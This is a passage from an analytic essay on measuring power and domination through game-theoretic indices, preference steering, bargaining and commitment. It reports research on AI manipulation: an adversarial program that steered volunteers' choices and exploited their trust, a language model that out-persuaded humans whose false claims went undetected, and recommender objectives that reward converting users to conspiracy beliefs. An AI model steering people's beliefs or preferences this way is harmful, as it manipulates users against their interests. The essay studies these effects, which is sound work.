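
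Player 3's value is −0.25. He wants an extreme outcome, which makes bargaining with him unattractive to player 2, so she makes a deal with player 1 instead. If he had been as moderate as player 2, the group would have chosen 0.5, which is closer to the outcome he actually prefers. A negative number therefore means that a player influences the outcome to his own disadvantage, not that he lacks influence.

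The measure also separates power from luck. Suppose that with probability 0.9 a cake goes straight to player 1, and otherwise player 2 proposes how to divide it, with both getting nothing if player 1 refuses. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1 accepts. Player 1 gets nine-tenths of the cake on average but has zero power, because the outcome would be the same whatever he wanted. Inferring power from how the gain is divided would give the wrong answer here, or at least would measure something different.

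### De Luca's index of power over another player

Görlach and Motz give each player a single number for influence over the outcome. For domination, we want to know who has power over whom. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) measures this with an index for each ordered pair of players.

De Luca first represents each player's attitudes as a row of weights, one for every player's payoff. The rows together form a matrix *V*. If we list the employer first, his row is (1, 0) when he cares only about his own payoff, (0, 1) when he cares only about the worker's, and (0, −1) when he only wants to minimize hers. Mixtures such as (0.8, 0.6) are also possible. Only the proportions matter, so he scales every row to length 1. When everybody is selfish, *V* is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

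Attitudes turn real payoffs into subjective ones. Player i's subjective payoff from an outcome is the sum of everyone's real payoffs, each multiplied by i's weight for that player. An employer with the row (0.8, 0.6) values mutual cooperation at 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 and cheating a hard-working employee at 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so he would rather pay her.

Next, a rule, μ, predicts an outcome from the subjective payoffs. De Luca leaves the choice of rule open, but requires the outcome to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with subjective payoffs that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. We then use the real payoffs to see what each player gets from that outcome.

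To find i's power over j, we keep all the other players selfish and imagine i first as wholly devoted to j and then as wholly hostile. The index is:

ρ(i, j) = (j's payoff when i is devoted to j − j's payoff when i is hostile to j) ÷ (j's payoff when everyone serves j − j's payoff when everyone works against j)

"Everyone" includes j. An index of 1 means i alone can move j's payoff across its whole range, and 0 means i's attitude makes no difference to j. De Luca calls this the local index, because the others stay selfish. His global version averages over all the attitudes the others might have.

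The local index has the practical advantage of not needing a common scale for the two players' payoffs, because it compares j's payoffs only with each other. Mixed attitudes do need a common scale, because a player who has them adds another player's payoffs to his own.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the employer and the worker play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The worker is selfish, so she slacks whether he is devoted or hostile to her. If he is devoted, he pays the bonus, because she gets more that way whatever she does, and she gets 5. If he is hostile, he withholds it and she gets 1. She would get the most, 5, if both of them served her interests (he pays, she slacks) and the least, 0, if both acted against them (he withholds, she works). The index of his power over her is therefore (5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 0) = 0.8.

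The payoff table is symmetrical, so her power over him is also 0.8, and each depends heavily on the other. De Luca's related formula for a player's power over her own payoff compares being selfish with trying to harm herself. It gives (1 − 0) ÷ 5, or 0.2, so each player has much more control over the other's payoff than over their own.

The payoff for mutual cooperation, 3, doesn't appear in this calculation. Raising it to 4 would make cooperating much more attractive but leave the index at 0.8. The index is also 0.8 for a game of chicken in which a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Yet a driver in chicken can make the other yield, and a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can't. The index measures how far each player can raise or lower the other's payoff, but not how well either can make the other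 do anything.

Now suppose that A chooses between giving B 5 and keeping 1, or giving B nothing and keeping 2, and that B has no move. B gets 5 if A is devoted to B and 0 if A is hostile. These are also the most and least B can get, so A's index over B is (5 − 0) ÷ (5 − 0) = 1. A keeps 2 whatever B's attitude, so B's index over A is (2 − 2) ÷ (2 − 1) = 0.

B's index over A is defined only if A's own payoff varies. If A got the same amount either way, the denominator would be zero. De Luca's 2024 paper includes a game of this kind, in which God chooses between salvation and damnation for man. The outcomes are worth 100 and −100 to man, but God is indifferent between them. An earlier form of the index in that paper gives God a power of 1 over man.

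### Power held and power exercised

De Luca uses the game of God and man to separate two kinds of power. A's potential power over B is how much A's goodwill or hostility could change B's welfare. A's actual power is the extent to which B acts for A's sake. God has all the potential power in the game, but actual power would be useless to him because man can't do anything. The slave owner who leaves his slave alone also has potential power.

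An agent can have actual power without potential power. In another of De Luca's models, four peasants sell their labour to a landowner, and the hourly wage falls as the total number of hours rises. The landowner makes no decisions, so he cannot reward or punish anyone. But a peasant can still defer to his wishes by working longer. The wage then falls for all four, but the deferential peasant earns more than the others because he sells more hours. If all four defer, the wage drops almost to the least they would accept and they are all poorer, so deference is a social dilemma in this model.

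A measure of actual power can closely resemble a measure of cooperation. *Power Relations in Game Theory* (De Luca, 2023) defines cooperation between two players as the sum of the weights that each puts on the other's payoff, and hierarchy as the difference between those weights. If a worker gives her employer's payoff a weight of one half and he gives hers none, cooperation and hierarchy are both one half. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of one quarter, cooperation is still one half but hierarchy is zero. De Luca remarks that slavery is in this sense an almost perfect form of cooperation, since master and slave work together for the good of the master.

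He then applies such weights to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players serve five years if both defect, and a lone cooperator serves six while the other goes free. Without influence, both defect and serve ten years between them. If one prisoner, the subordinate, comes to care about the other's sentence as much as his own, he cooperates while the other still defects. Their total falls to six years, but the subordinate serves all six, one more than before.

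### Choosing the equilibrium and the preferences

All of these numbers depend on which equilibrium we expect. Görlach and Motz apply their measure to a husband and wife who divide their time between paid work and housework that benefits them both. Each gets their own earnings plus β times the logarithm of the total time the couple spends on housework. Suppose both earn a wage of 1 and β is 0.6. Each then wants the housework to take up 0.6 of one person's time in total, and any division of it between them is an equilibrium.

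If convention leaves all of it to the wife, the formula gives the husband a power of about 0.69 and the wife about 0.09. If every division is equally likely, both have about 0.39, even though wages, tastes and options are the same in both calculations. A convention that always favours husbands may well be part of their power, so the difference isn't simply an error. But two researchers with the same payoff table can report very different amounts of power, so a reader needs to know what each assumed.

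De Luca's rule discards any equilibrium that another one Pareto-dominates. In effect he assumes that the players can coordinate, which real groups often fail to do. He accepts that a different rule, such as one that favours the less risky equilibrium, might change the results.

The choice of hypothetical preferences matters just as much. Görlach and Motz leave the range of relevant preferences to the researcher, although their final formula uses only those that the actual players have. De Luca objects to this discretion and instead includes every mixture of goodwill and malice. Keith Dowding, who raised the problem about coalitions, varies only other people's preferences. *Power and Luck* quotes his definition of power as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, in all possible worlds that differ from ours only in those preferences. The player who usually receives the cake does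 well in all of those worlds, so he looks powerful by Dowding's definition, unless we count only what he gets by acting. Görlach and Motz vary the player's own preferences instead and find that he has no power.

### Groups and third parties

Suppose that two managers can dismiss a worker only if both sign, and that signing is slightly inconvenient for each. The worker gets 5 if she stays and 0 if she is dismissed. A self-interested manager won't sign, so if only one manager is hostile, she keeps her job. Each manager's local index over her is therefore 0. If both are hostile, she gets 0, so together they have complete control over her payoff. The global index would capture some of this joint power, because it also covers cases in which the second manager is hostile, but a table of local indices would wrongly suggest that the managers have no power over her.

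Voting theorists have long measured a player's power by what the player adds to coalitions. According to *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017), the Banzhaf value is a player's average marginal contribution over all coalitions. For example, three shareholders with 49, 49 and 2 votes need 51 to pass a motion. Any two of them can pass it, so each shareholder makes a losing coalition win by joining it in two of the four possible combinations of the others. All three have a Banzhaf value of one half, so the smallest shareholder has as much voting power as the others. Görlach and Motz show that their own measure, averaged over suitable distributions of preferences, reproduces the Banzhaf value and its main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index.

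Some power works through people who don't seem to be involved. In *One Kind of Power*, Basu (1986) discusses George Akerlof's model of a caste society. In this model, when someone breaks a caste taboo in a transaction, people who had no part in it treat him differently afterwards. An employer may refuse to hire someone from a lower caste only because he fears how his customers would react, even if he has nothing against her. If we model only the employer and the worker, we miss this threat. We could add the customers as players, but we would have to know that they mattered, and in a large society it isn't obvious where to stop adding people.

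### From influence to domination

A surgeon has an index of 1 over an anaesthetised patient, and the patient has an index of 0 over the surgeon. The values are the same for a slave owner backed by the law and his slave. Most people would say that only the slave is dominated, because hospitals, courts and professional bodies restrain the surgeon. The index does not account for these restraints.

If a court fined A 11 units for giving B nothing in the game where A decides whether B gets 5 or 0, a selfish A would give B the 5. A's index over B would still be 1, because a wholly hostile A places no weight on its own payoff and would pay any fine to hurt B. Only a restraint that takes the option away can lower the index. The index therefore measures material capacity, and it does not distinguish a parent who would go to prison for beating a child from a slave owner who would not be punished for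 beating a slave.

One fix, suggested by De Luca's matrix, is to measure how much malice A needs before it harms B. Without the fine, A gives B something only if it cares about B's payoff at least a fifth as much as its own. With the fine, A gives B something unless it cares about hurting B more than twice as much as about its own payoff. These thresholds distinguish a restrained agent from an unrestrained one, but they require a common scale for the two players' payoffs. Gädeke's objection still applies, since the fine only makes abuse less likely.

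We would also need to know who controls the fine. If A can bribe the judge, or B can't afford to go to court, the fine protects B much less than a fine of that size otherwise would. We would have to include the judge as a player in the game to calculate A's influence over him and whether B can start proceedings. Pettit would also ask whether B shares control over the judge, which depends on more institutions than most games include.

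The index does depend on exit options. If B can leave and get 4, a hostile A can reduce B's payoff only from 5 to 4, and A's index falls from 1 to 0.2. This makes it fairly easy to build in Lovett's requirement that the weaker party would lose a good deal by leaving.

McCammon's requirement, that A can make refusing worse for B than cooperating, is harder to measure. A must be able to see what B does and respond to it, and we would have to measure the gap between what B gets after complying and what B gets after refusing. De Luca (2024) argues that A can use threats to turn potential power into actual power only if B can do something for A in return, because otherwise A has nothing to demand. In the game where the indices are 1 and 0, B has nothing to offer, so A can ruin B but can't make B work. The employer can make the worker work, and wants to, because her choices affect his payoff and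 her index over him is therefore above zero. We can't get an index of domination by subtracting one player's influence from the other's, because the difference is largest where compliance is impossible.

Even an index with all these additions would treat B's payoff function as fixed and measure how much A can raise or lower B's payoff. If A can change what B wants, B may value the treatment it gets from A so highly that the measured harm disappears.

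## Is steering another agent's preferences or learning a form of domination?

So far, the employer could make the worker stay late by paying her more or threatening to dismiss her. Suppose he instead convinces her that decent people don't leave at five. She now stays because she wants to, and would stay even if he offered to let her go home. A payoff table drawn up afterwards would show that she likes long hours, but not that he influenced her to like them.

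He could have worked on any of four things:

- her options, by docking the pay of anyone who leaves early;
- her beliefs, by telling her that no other firm is hiring;
- her preferences, by getting her to care about being the sort of person who stays;
- the way she learns, by choosing which of her efforts to praise until she has picked up habits that suit him.

Pettit's definition of interference covers options and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of misrepresenting an option is telling a gullible person that only idiots cycle. This comes close to influencing preferences, because "only idiots cycle" is more a judgment about cyclists than a factual claim about cycling.

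Baumann and Cramer, in *Power over the Minds of Others*, distinguish changing someone's preferences from changing his goals. A preference is a fairly stable ranking, such as preferring a walk to a book when the sun is out and the book when it rains. A goal is what someone aims at, given his preferences and his beliefs about the circumstances. A false forecast of rain keeps him indoors without changing his preferences, and a robber's gun changes what a victim does with his wallet without changing his preferences either. This suggests a rough test for the worker. If she goes home at five once the threat is gone or somebody has corrected the lie, her employer never changed her preferences.

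### Power over someone who doesn't want to refuse

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Baumann and Cramer point out that this definition fits badly with power over preferences, since it is unclear how anyone could shape another person's will against that person's will. If the steering succeeds, the person no longer wants to resist.

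This problem is central to the political theorist Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974). One agent, A, can have power over another, B, by winning open conflicts or by keeping B's complaints off the agenda. Lukes added that A can also shape what B wants, so that B never has a complaint. To distinguish a steered person's contentment from anyone else's, he appealed to B's interests, which B may misjudge. This invites the objection that somebody else has to know B's interests better than B does. But if we define B's interests by what B actually values, we can't recognise domination when A has brainwashed B thoroughly enough.

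Under definitions based on a capacity to interfere, an agent can be dominated even if its preferences have been steered so that it welcomes its situation. A contented slave still has an owner who could whip him, and an employer can still dismiss a worker who has come to love overtime. These definitions do not cover cases where steering is the only power A has. For example, a charismatic friend might have no control over the worker's income and tell her no lies, but gradually bring her to want to give him her savings. He has not removed, replaced or misrepresented any of her options, so on Pettit's definition he has not interfered. He has also not made refusing worse for her than cooperating, as McCammon's definition requires. De Luca's index misses this case too, because it treats her payoffs as fixed.

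Baumann and Cramer fill part of the gap by bringing in time. On their account, A has power over B's preferences if A can secure the cooperation of a B who was initially unwilling, by a route that bypasses B's free and rational consent, and B can't do the same to A. They describe four such routes, and an employer could use all of them:

- he can shape her surroundings, since people tend to want what their environment offers, as people in the mountains take up skiing;
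- he can work on her information, her emotions or her self-confidence;
- he can influence how she interprets her own motives, which are often vague until she puts them into words;
- he can promote a work ethic by which she judges some of her wants to be shameful.

The comparison with an earlier, unwilling self works well for the worker but badly for someone whose upbringing shaped her wants from the start, because she has no earlier self who would have refused.

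According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson uses "constitutive domination" to mean the way a community's norms and institutions shape people's reasoning until they accept its power relations as legitimate. He thinks republican theorists have been misled by their favourite examples, slavery and despotism, in which rulers relied on violence. Rulers need much less violence where people accept an ideology. For example, a worker may take any pointless job on offer because her self-respect depends on not being a slacker, and she won't regard her boss's power as arbitrary.

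Someone's preferences may be steered without any agent controlling the process. The philosopher Sharon Krause recalls her mother telling her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Her mother was trying to change how Krause wanted to walk, but she had not invented the norm she was passing on. On a view like Thompson's, patriarchal ideology dominates them both. When the question is about two agents, it helps to ask whether one can choose which norms the other absorbs. An employer who designs a training programme has much more choice over this than Krause's mother had.

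### A definition of steering power

The following definition is a synthesis, and none of these writers states it in this form. Let B's internal state include its beliefs, its preferences and whatever it uses to learn. That state changes over time, partly because of what A does:

B's next state = *f*(B's present state, A's action, everything else)

A's steering power over B is the set of states that A can bring about in B with a given amount of time and resources. B likewise has a set of states it can bring about in A. Steering power is asymmetric when A's set is much larger than B's, or contains far more of the states that matter to either agent.

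The first part resembles a model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), where an AI system's action affects both the state of the world and a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens. The limits on time and cost are needed because almost anyone could change almost anyone else with unlimited amounts of both. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026), a review of mathematical models of manipulation, proves a result of this kind. In a standard model where people move towards the opinions of those they listen to, an outsider who can influence each person directly can bring everyone to any chosen opinion, whatever opinions they start with. The models therefore usually add a cost that rises with the strength of the influence and the distance remaining to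 the target. In simulations covered by the review, extreme targets also take much longer to reach.

A modest difference in attention can decide the outcome. Suppose A and B each have an opinion between 0 and 100, with A starting at 100 and B at 0. In every round, each moves to a weighted average of the two opinions. B gives A's opinion a weight of 0.4 and its own 0.6, while A gives B's opinion a weight of only 0.02 and its own 0.98.

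| Round | A's opinion | B's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 98 | 40 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 95.6 | 89.0 |
| 10 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Eventually | 95.2 | 95.2 |

The sum of 0.4 times A's opinion and 0.02 times B's never changes, so it determines the final figure. The sum is 40 at the start. When both hold the same opinion *x*, it is 0.42*x*, so *x* is 40 ÷ 0.42, or 95.2. In general, A's starting view has about 95% of the weight in the consensus (0.4 ÷ 0.42).

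The weights affect the final consensus only through their ratio. If both weights were a tenth as large, with B giving A's view 0.04 and A giving B's view 0.002, the two would reach the same consensus, but B would need more than 60 rounds to get as close to it as it got in five. A would then have little power to steer B within five rounds. B can also restore equality without gaining any influence over A. If B lowered its weight on A's view to 0.02, matching A's original weight on B's view, the two would meet halfway.

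In this example, A may simply be stubborn about its opinion without steering B. A steers if it chooses what to say for its effect on B. For example, if A believes 50 but wants B at 40 after one round, it can claim to believe 100. This works only as long as B keeps the weight it gives A's opinion at 0.4, so an A that could also control how much B trusts it would have power over how B learns.

### Experiments on steering people

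Nobody can list all the states that one person could bring about in another, but an experiment can show that they include the ones the experimenters brought about.

In an early demonstration, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020) trained programs to steer people's choices. No volunteer would sit through the training, so they first fitted a neural network to records of how people play a game. They then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer this imitation player, and finally tried the adversary on real people.

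In one game, volunteers repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to make people favour one side, but had to put exactly 25 rewards on each side over the game. The 157 volunteers chose the favoured side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

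The adversary did this mainly by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target side when a volunteer was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the volunteer was likely to miss them. If a volunteer tended to return to the target after one disappointing try elsewhere, the adversary put a reward on the other side just after he had left it. The volunteers had the same two squares to choose from throughout, and every face accurately showed what the choice had earned. Power over learning deserves a separate place in the list of targets because the volunteers learned something misleading from accurate feedback.

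Steering also depends on knowing the learner. The adversary designed to steer people succeeded only 55% of the time against a simple learning algorithm. Other researchers have built algorithms that shape how algorithms learn.

The researchers also used a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a volunteer received 20 units and could send any number of them to a trustee, who got three times that amount and could send some back. If the volunteer sent 10, the trustee received 30, and returning a third of it would leave each of them with 20. Two versions of the adversary played the trustee. The first, trained to earn as much as possible, made generous repayments early on, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. The second, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, also built up trust but kept repaying. The first version earned more than the second, while the second left a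 smaller gap between the players' earnings.

These results are weak evidence of how much an agent can steer others in ordinary life. In the game with the squares, the adversary controlled every consequence of the volunteers' choices, which no employer does. Most of the volunteers also had little at stake, and their habits may not have lasted beyond the session.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied a more everyday kind of influence. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, people chatted by text with either a language model or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

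| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by about 4 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Normally it replied with almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the number of checkable claims, which was about 37 in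 a conversation with the unrestricted AI and 12 with the restricted one.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The steering mostly wore off. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the chats about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with strangers. But people may talk to such systems many times, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up.

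### Teachers and honest persuaders

Unequal influence cannot be enough for domination, because a good mathematics teacher changes her pupils' minds far more than they change hers, as does a doctor with a patient she talks out of smoking using accurate evidence. Several criteria might distinguish the teacher and the doctor from a cult leader.

One candidate is concealment. The volunteers who chose between squares presumably didn't know that a program was steering them toward one side, and it would have been less effective if they had. But a teacher who hides the answer so that her pupils will work it out is also steering them covertly, and few would object. Open steering can still be domination, as when a cult leader announces that he intends to remake his followers' desires and then does so. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make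 them less persuasive. Concealment matters mainly because it takes away the chance to object, so the ability to resist may be the better candidate.

To resist, B has to be able at least to walk away and to tell good reasons from bad ones. Participants in the persuasion study could end the chat after their second message, but they were poor judges of what they read. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

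This changes the case of the honest persuader. If his listeners can't detect lies, he could lead them to a false conclusion as easily as to a true one, and only his scruples prevent it. For a republican, he is like the considerate employer, who has the power and declines to use it. A pupil who can follow a proof is better off because she can catch her teacher's mistakes. The patient can't repeat the medical trials, but she can ask another doctor, and a medical board can punish the first one for lying. On this view, an honest persuader avoids dominating his listeners only if lying would probably fail or bring him some penalty.

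Reversibility is less useful as a test. Learning to read is irreversible, but it isn't a form of domination. Steering that fades can still do permanent damage, since the donor's money stays with the charity, or with a fraudster, after the enthusiasm has gone. The most worrying changes may be reversible in principle, but the person no longer wants to reverse them. Still, a temporary effect limits how long A can keep a hold over B without further work, so reversibility affects how serious the domination is.

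The remaining test is whose interest the steering serves. The two trustees had the same moves available and played against the same kind of people, but one used its position to exploit them and the other to treat them fairly. Kittay, for whom domination requires abuse, could say that only the selfish trustee dominates anyone. Pettit could not distinguish the trustees by their behaviour, because the one that steered people towards a fair outcome might have chosen otherwise. The test divides the philosophers much as the case of the considerate employer does. Another problem with the test is that steering can change what B counts as an interest.

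### Which preferences should judge the change?

Carroll and colleagues make this problem precise with an example. An AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would want always to see them, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, which the researchers call "normative ambiguity".

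Suppose the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Showing him the first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, because he still hates it. Each later one gains 100, because by then he likes them. After three, the total is 100 points, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have an objective of roughly this form.

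Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy by this standard is to feed him conspiracy theories for ever. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and give the example of Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns when he first talks to a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served Charlie's initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

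We can't tell from the numbers which of the two Bobs should decide. Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves have the same structure as the conspiracy theory case, but many parents would insist on the lessons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring changes in preferences and conclude that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations.

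Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubts that manipulation has a clean definition. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that our idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of yours. This assumes that your will normally has no causes, when in fact all your desires have causes. He adds that our words for influence partly express approval, so people call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

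Byrnes then considers possible replacements. We might compare what a person ends up wanting with what she would have wanted if the other agent had done nothing, but telling someone a plain truth can also change what she wants. We might require the other agent to have no stake in what she ends up wanting, but that would rule out good teaching, because a teacher has to care whether the pupil understands and plan how to make that happen, and what people believe affects what they want. Or we might ask what she would want after unlimited reflection under good conditions, and count only influence away from that as manipulation. Byrnes thinks this last idea is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to build a machine that would care about it.

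A commenter on Byrnes's essay was more hopeful that a workable idea of non-manipulation exists. The commenter argued that a mind that breaks big problems into smaller ones has to stop the parts working on one from taking over the parts working on another. Byrnes replied that human minds don't contain separate parts of that kind.

His doubts are most serious for anyone who wants to build the concept into a very capable machine, which might find and exploit any vagueness in it. A theory of domination can tolerate more vagueness because it doesn't have to decide whether the later Bob's preferences are better than the earlier Bob's. Domination concerns who controls the change and who could stop it. On that basis, steering is a form of domination when A can move B's beliefs, preferences or learning far more than B can move A's, and B has no effective check on how A does it. A teacher can have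 far more influence over a student than the student has in return without dominating the student, provided the student has an effective check on how the teacher uses it.

The check is the difficult part, because B's willingness to use it depends on preferences and beliefs that A may already have changed. For example, a right to leave does not protect B if A has taught B to fear leaving. Alice, another character in Carroll and colleagues' paper, tries to avoid this problem by telling her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The instruction protects her if the assistant influences what she wants, but it also binds her if she changes her mind on her own, and it relies on the same assistant to carry it out.

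A better check therefore comes partly from people or institutions outside both agents, which A can't steer as easily as it steers B. Participants in the persuasion study went back to plenty of outside influences, such as friends, newspapers and rival arguments, and most of the effect was gone within months. Cult leaders who want lasting influence usually begin by removing this kind of check, cutting their followers off from their families.

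## How does one agent come to control another?

One agent can gain control over another without changing its mind, by making it harder to leave. When a cult leader cuts his followers off from their families, they lose people who might argue with him, but they also lose the homes, money and company they could have gone back to.

### Having somewhere else to go

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this idea. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A can provide, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson set the two equal:

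A's power over B = B's dependence on A

B's power over A = A's dependence on B

Power belongs to a relationship rather than a person, since someone can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. Two people who badly need each other have a great deal of power over each other, even if that power is equal and neither gets his way more often.

In Emerson's main example, two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B. B will agree to A's proposals more often, and both children will start to see themselves in these roles. This can happen without A doing anything to B, and without either child understanding it.

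Emerson thought such relationships are unstable because A's demands give B a reason to change the relationship. B can lose interest in playing, make another friend, team up with C to deal with A, or offer A enough admiration that A values B's company more. Workers who form a union are teaming up in the same way.

B can also learn to mind A's demands less. For example, a worker may come to believe that decent people stay late, even if her employer has never tried to persuade her of it. Emerson called this "cost reduction" and pointed out that it leaves A's power intact, so A can make new demands.

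There is little direct evidence for the theory from workplaces here. *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power* and sources of dependency reports a survey of 53 managers, in which those who depended more on others felt that their positions gave them less power. The survey measured perceptions, and a correlation can't show whether the dependence or the feeling of having less power came first.

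We can put numbers into Emerson's equations when the parties are dividing money. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 10 units together. Without the worker, the employer would get 4, and without him she would get nothing. Working together gains them 10 − 4 − 0 = 6. If they divide the gain equally, each gets 3 more than they would without the other, so he receives 7 and she receives 3. If she could also get 4 without him, they would receive 5 each.

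When he gets 7 and she gets 3, each would lose 3 if the deal collapsed, so in money terms neither depends on the other more. At an even split, he would have lost only 1 by leaving and she would have lost 5, so he could have pressed for more. The unequal division has used up that advantage. But they are equally dependent only in a narrow sense, because if the deal collapsed she would lose her whole income and he would lose less than half of his.

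The calculation also assumes that the employer's 4 affects the deal even if he would never leave to collect it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, analysed bargaining as a series of moves and concluded that an exit option makes no difference unless the bargainer would take it over the deal he could otherwise get. The worker can then ignore a threat to leave over an even split, because the employer would be giving up 5 to get 4, so they settle on 5 each. If his exit option rose to 6, she would have to give him 6, leaving her with 4. Their experiment favoured this prediction over the conventional calculation.

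Which answer fits depends on when he receives the 4. If his machines would keep earning it during a strike, a delay costs him less than it costs her, and 7 and 3 is the better prediction. If he has to end the talks and hire somebody else to get it, 5 and 5 is better. An exit option too small to affect the bargain can still limit domination. Being able to get 2 elsewhere may not raise a worker's pay, but it prevents her employer from pushing her below 2.

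### Binding oneself first

Exit options often leave much of a deal's terms undecided. If the employer can get 4 without a deal and the worker can get nothing, both are better off with any deal that gives the employer more than 4 and the worker more than 0. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the side that can give up its freedom to concede often gets the better terms within such a range.

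His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that he values at $20,000. If the seller knows how much he values it, she won't believe him when he says that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying one dollar more would then cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

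The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it. She might undo it, for instance, by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling therefore thought that such contracts are weaker than they look, unless the third party is hard to reach.

In chicken, a driver can commit herself to going straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. The payoffs are again 5 for going straight alone, 3 each if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Once the other driver sees her do this, he can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 5. He could have done the same to her, so one driver can control the other without being stronger. But if both throw their wheels out at the same moment, they crash.

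Committing to a strategy is useless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it can work against a program that learns by trial and error, because the program adapts to whatever the committed player keeps doing.

Weakness can help a bargainer commit. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted less than $2. They can then truthfully tell management that they can't concede. Poor communication can help too, because a bargainer who is known to be out of reach won't have heard of the other side's commitment and so can't be deterred by it.

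However, some parties can commit better than others. A party that has many similar negotiations can stake its reputation on each one, with the excuse that if it did this for you it would have to do it for everybody. That excuse is available to an employer with 500 workers but not to a worker with one employer.

Commitment doesn't fit easily under Pettit's definition of domination, which requires the power to interfere at will. A driver in a game of chicken who throws away her steering wheel gives up that power, because she can no longer choose to spare the other driver. Her ability to decide repeatedly whether to commit herself, and to what, is more worrying. If only one side has this ability, the other has to accept whatever terms the first side picks.

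### Seeing without being seen

Bargainers rarely know each other's exit options for certain. Suppose the worker can't check what her employer could earn without her, and he claims that it is 8 when it is really 4. If she believes him and they divide the supposed gain of 2 equally, he gets 9 and she gets 1 instead of 3. She can't mislead him in the same way if he already knows that nobody else will hire her.

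Predicting what the other side will do is most useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. When a child hides a coin in one hand and a friend has to guess which, the friend wins every time if he can read her face. Knowing that he can read it doesn't help her unless she can also learn to hide her expression.

In chicken, by contrast, the ability to predict can be a handicap. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post about a game that a reader identified as chicken, explains why. The predictable driver reasons that the predictor will go straight if he foresees her swerving, and swerve if he foresees her going straight. So she goes straight, and he swerves. Being predictable gives her the same advantage as throwing away her steering wheel. The political scientist Steven Brams calls this kind of problem the paradox of omniscience, and *The Paradox of Omniscience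 and the Theory of Moves* considers how changing the rules might help the all-knowing player.

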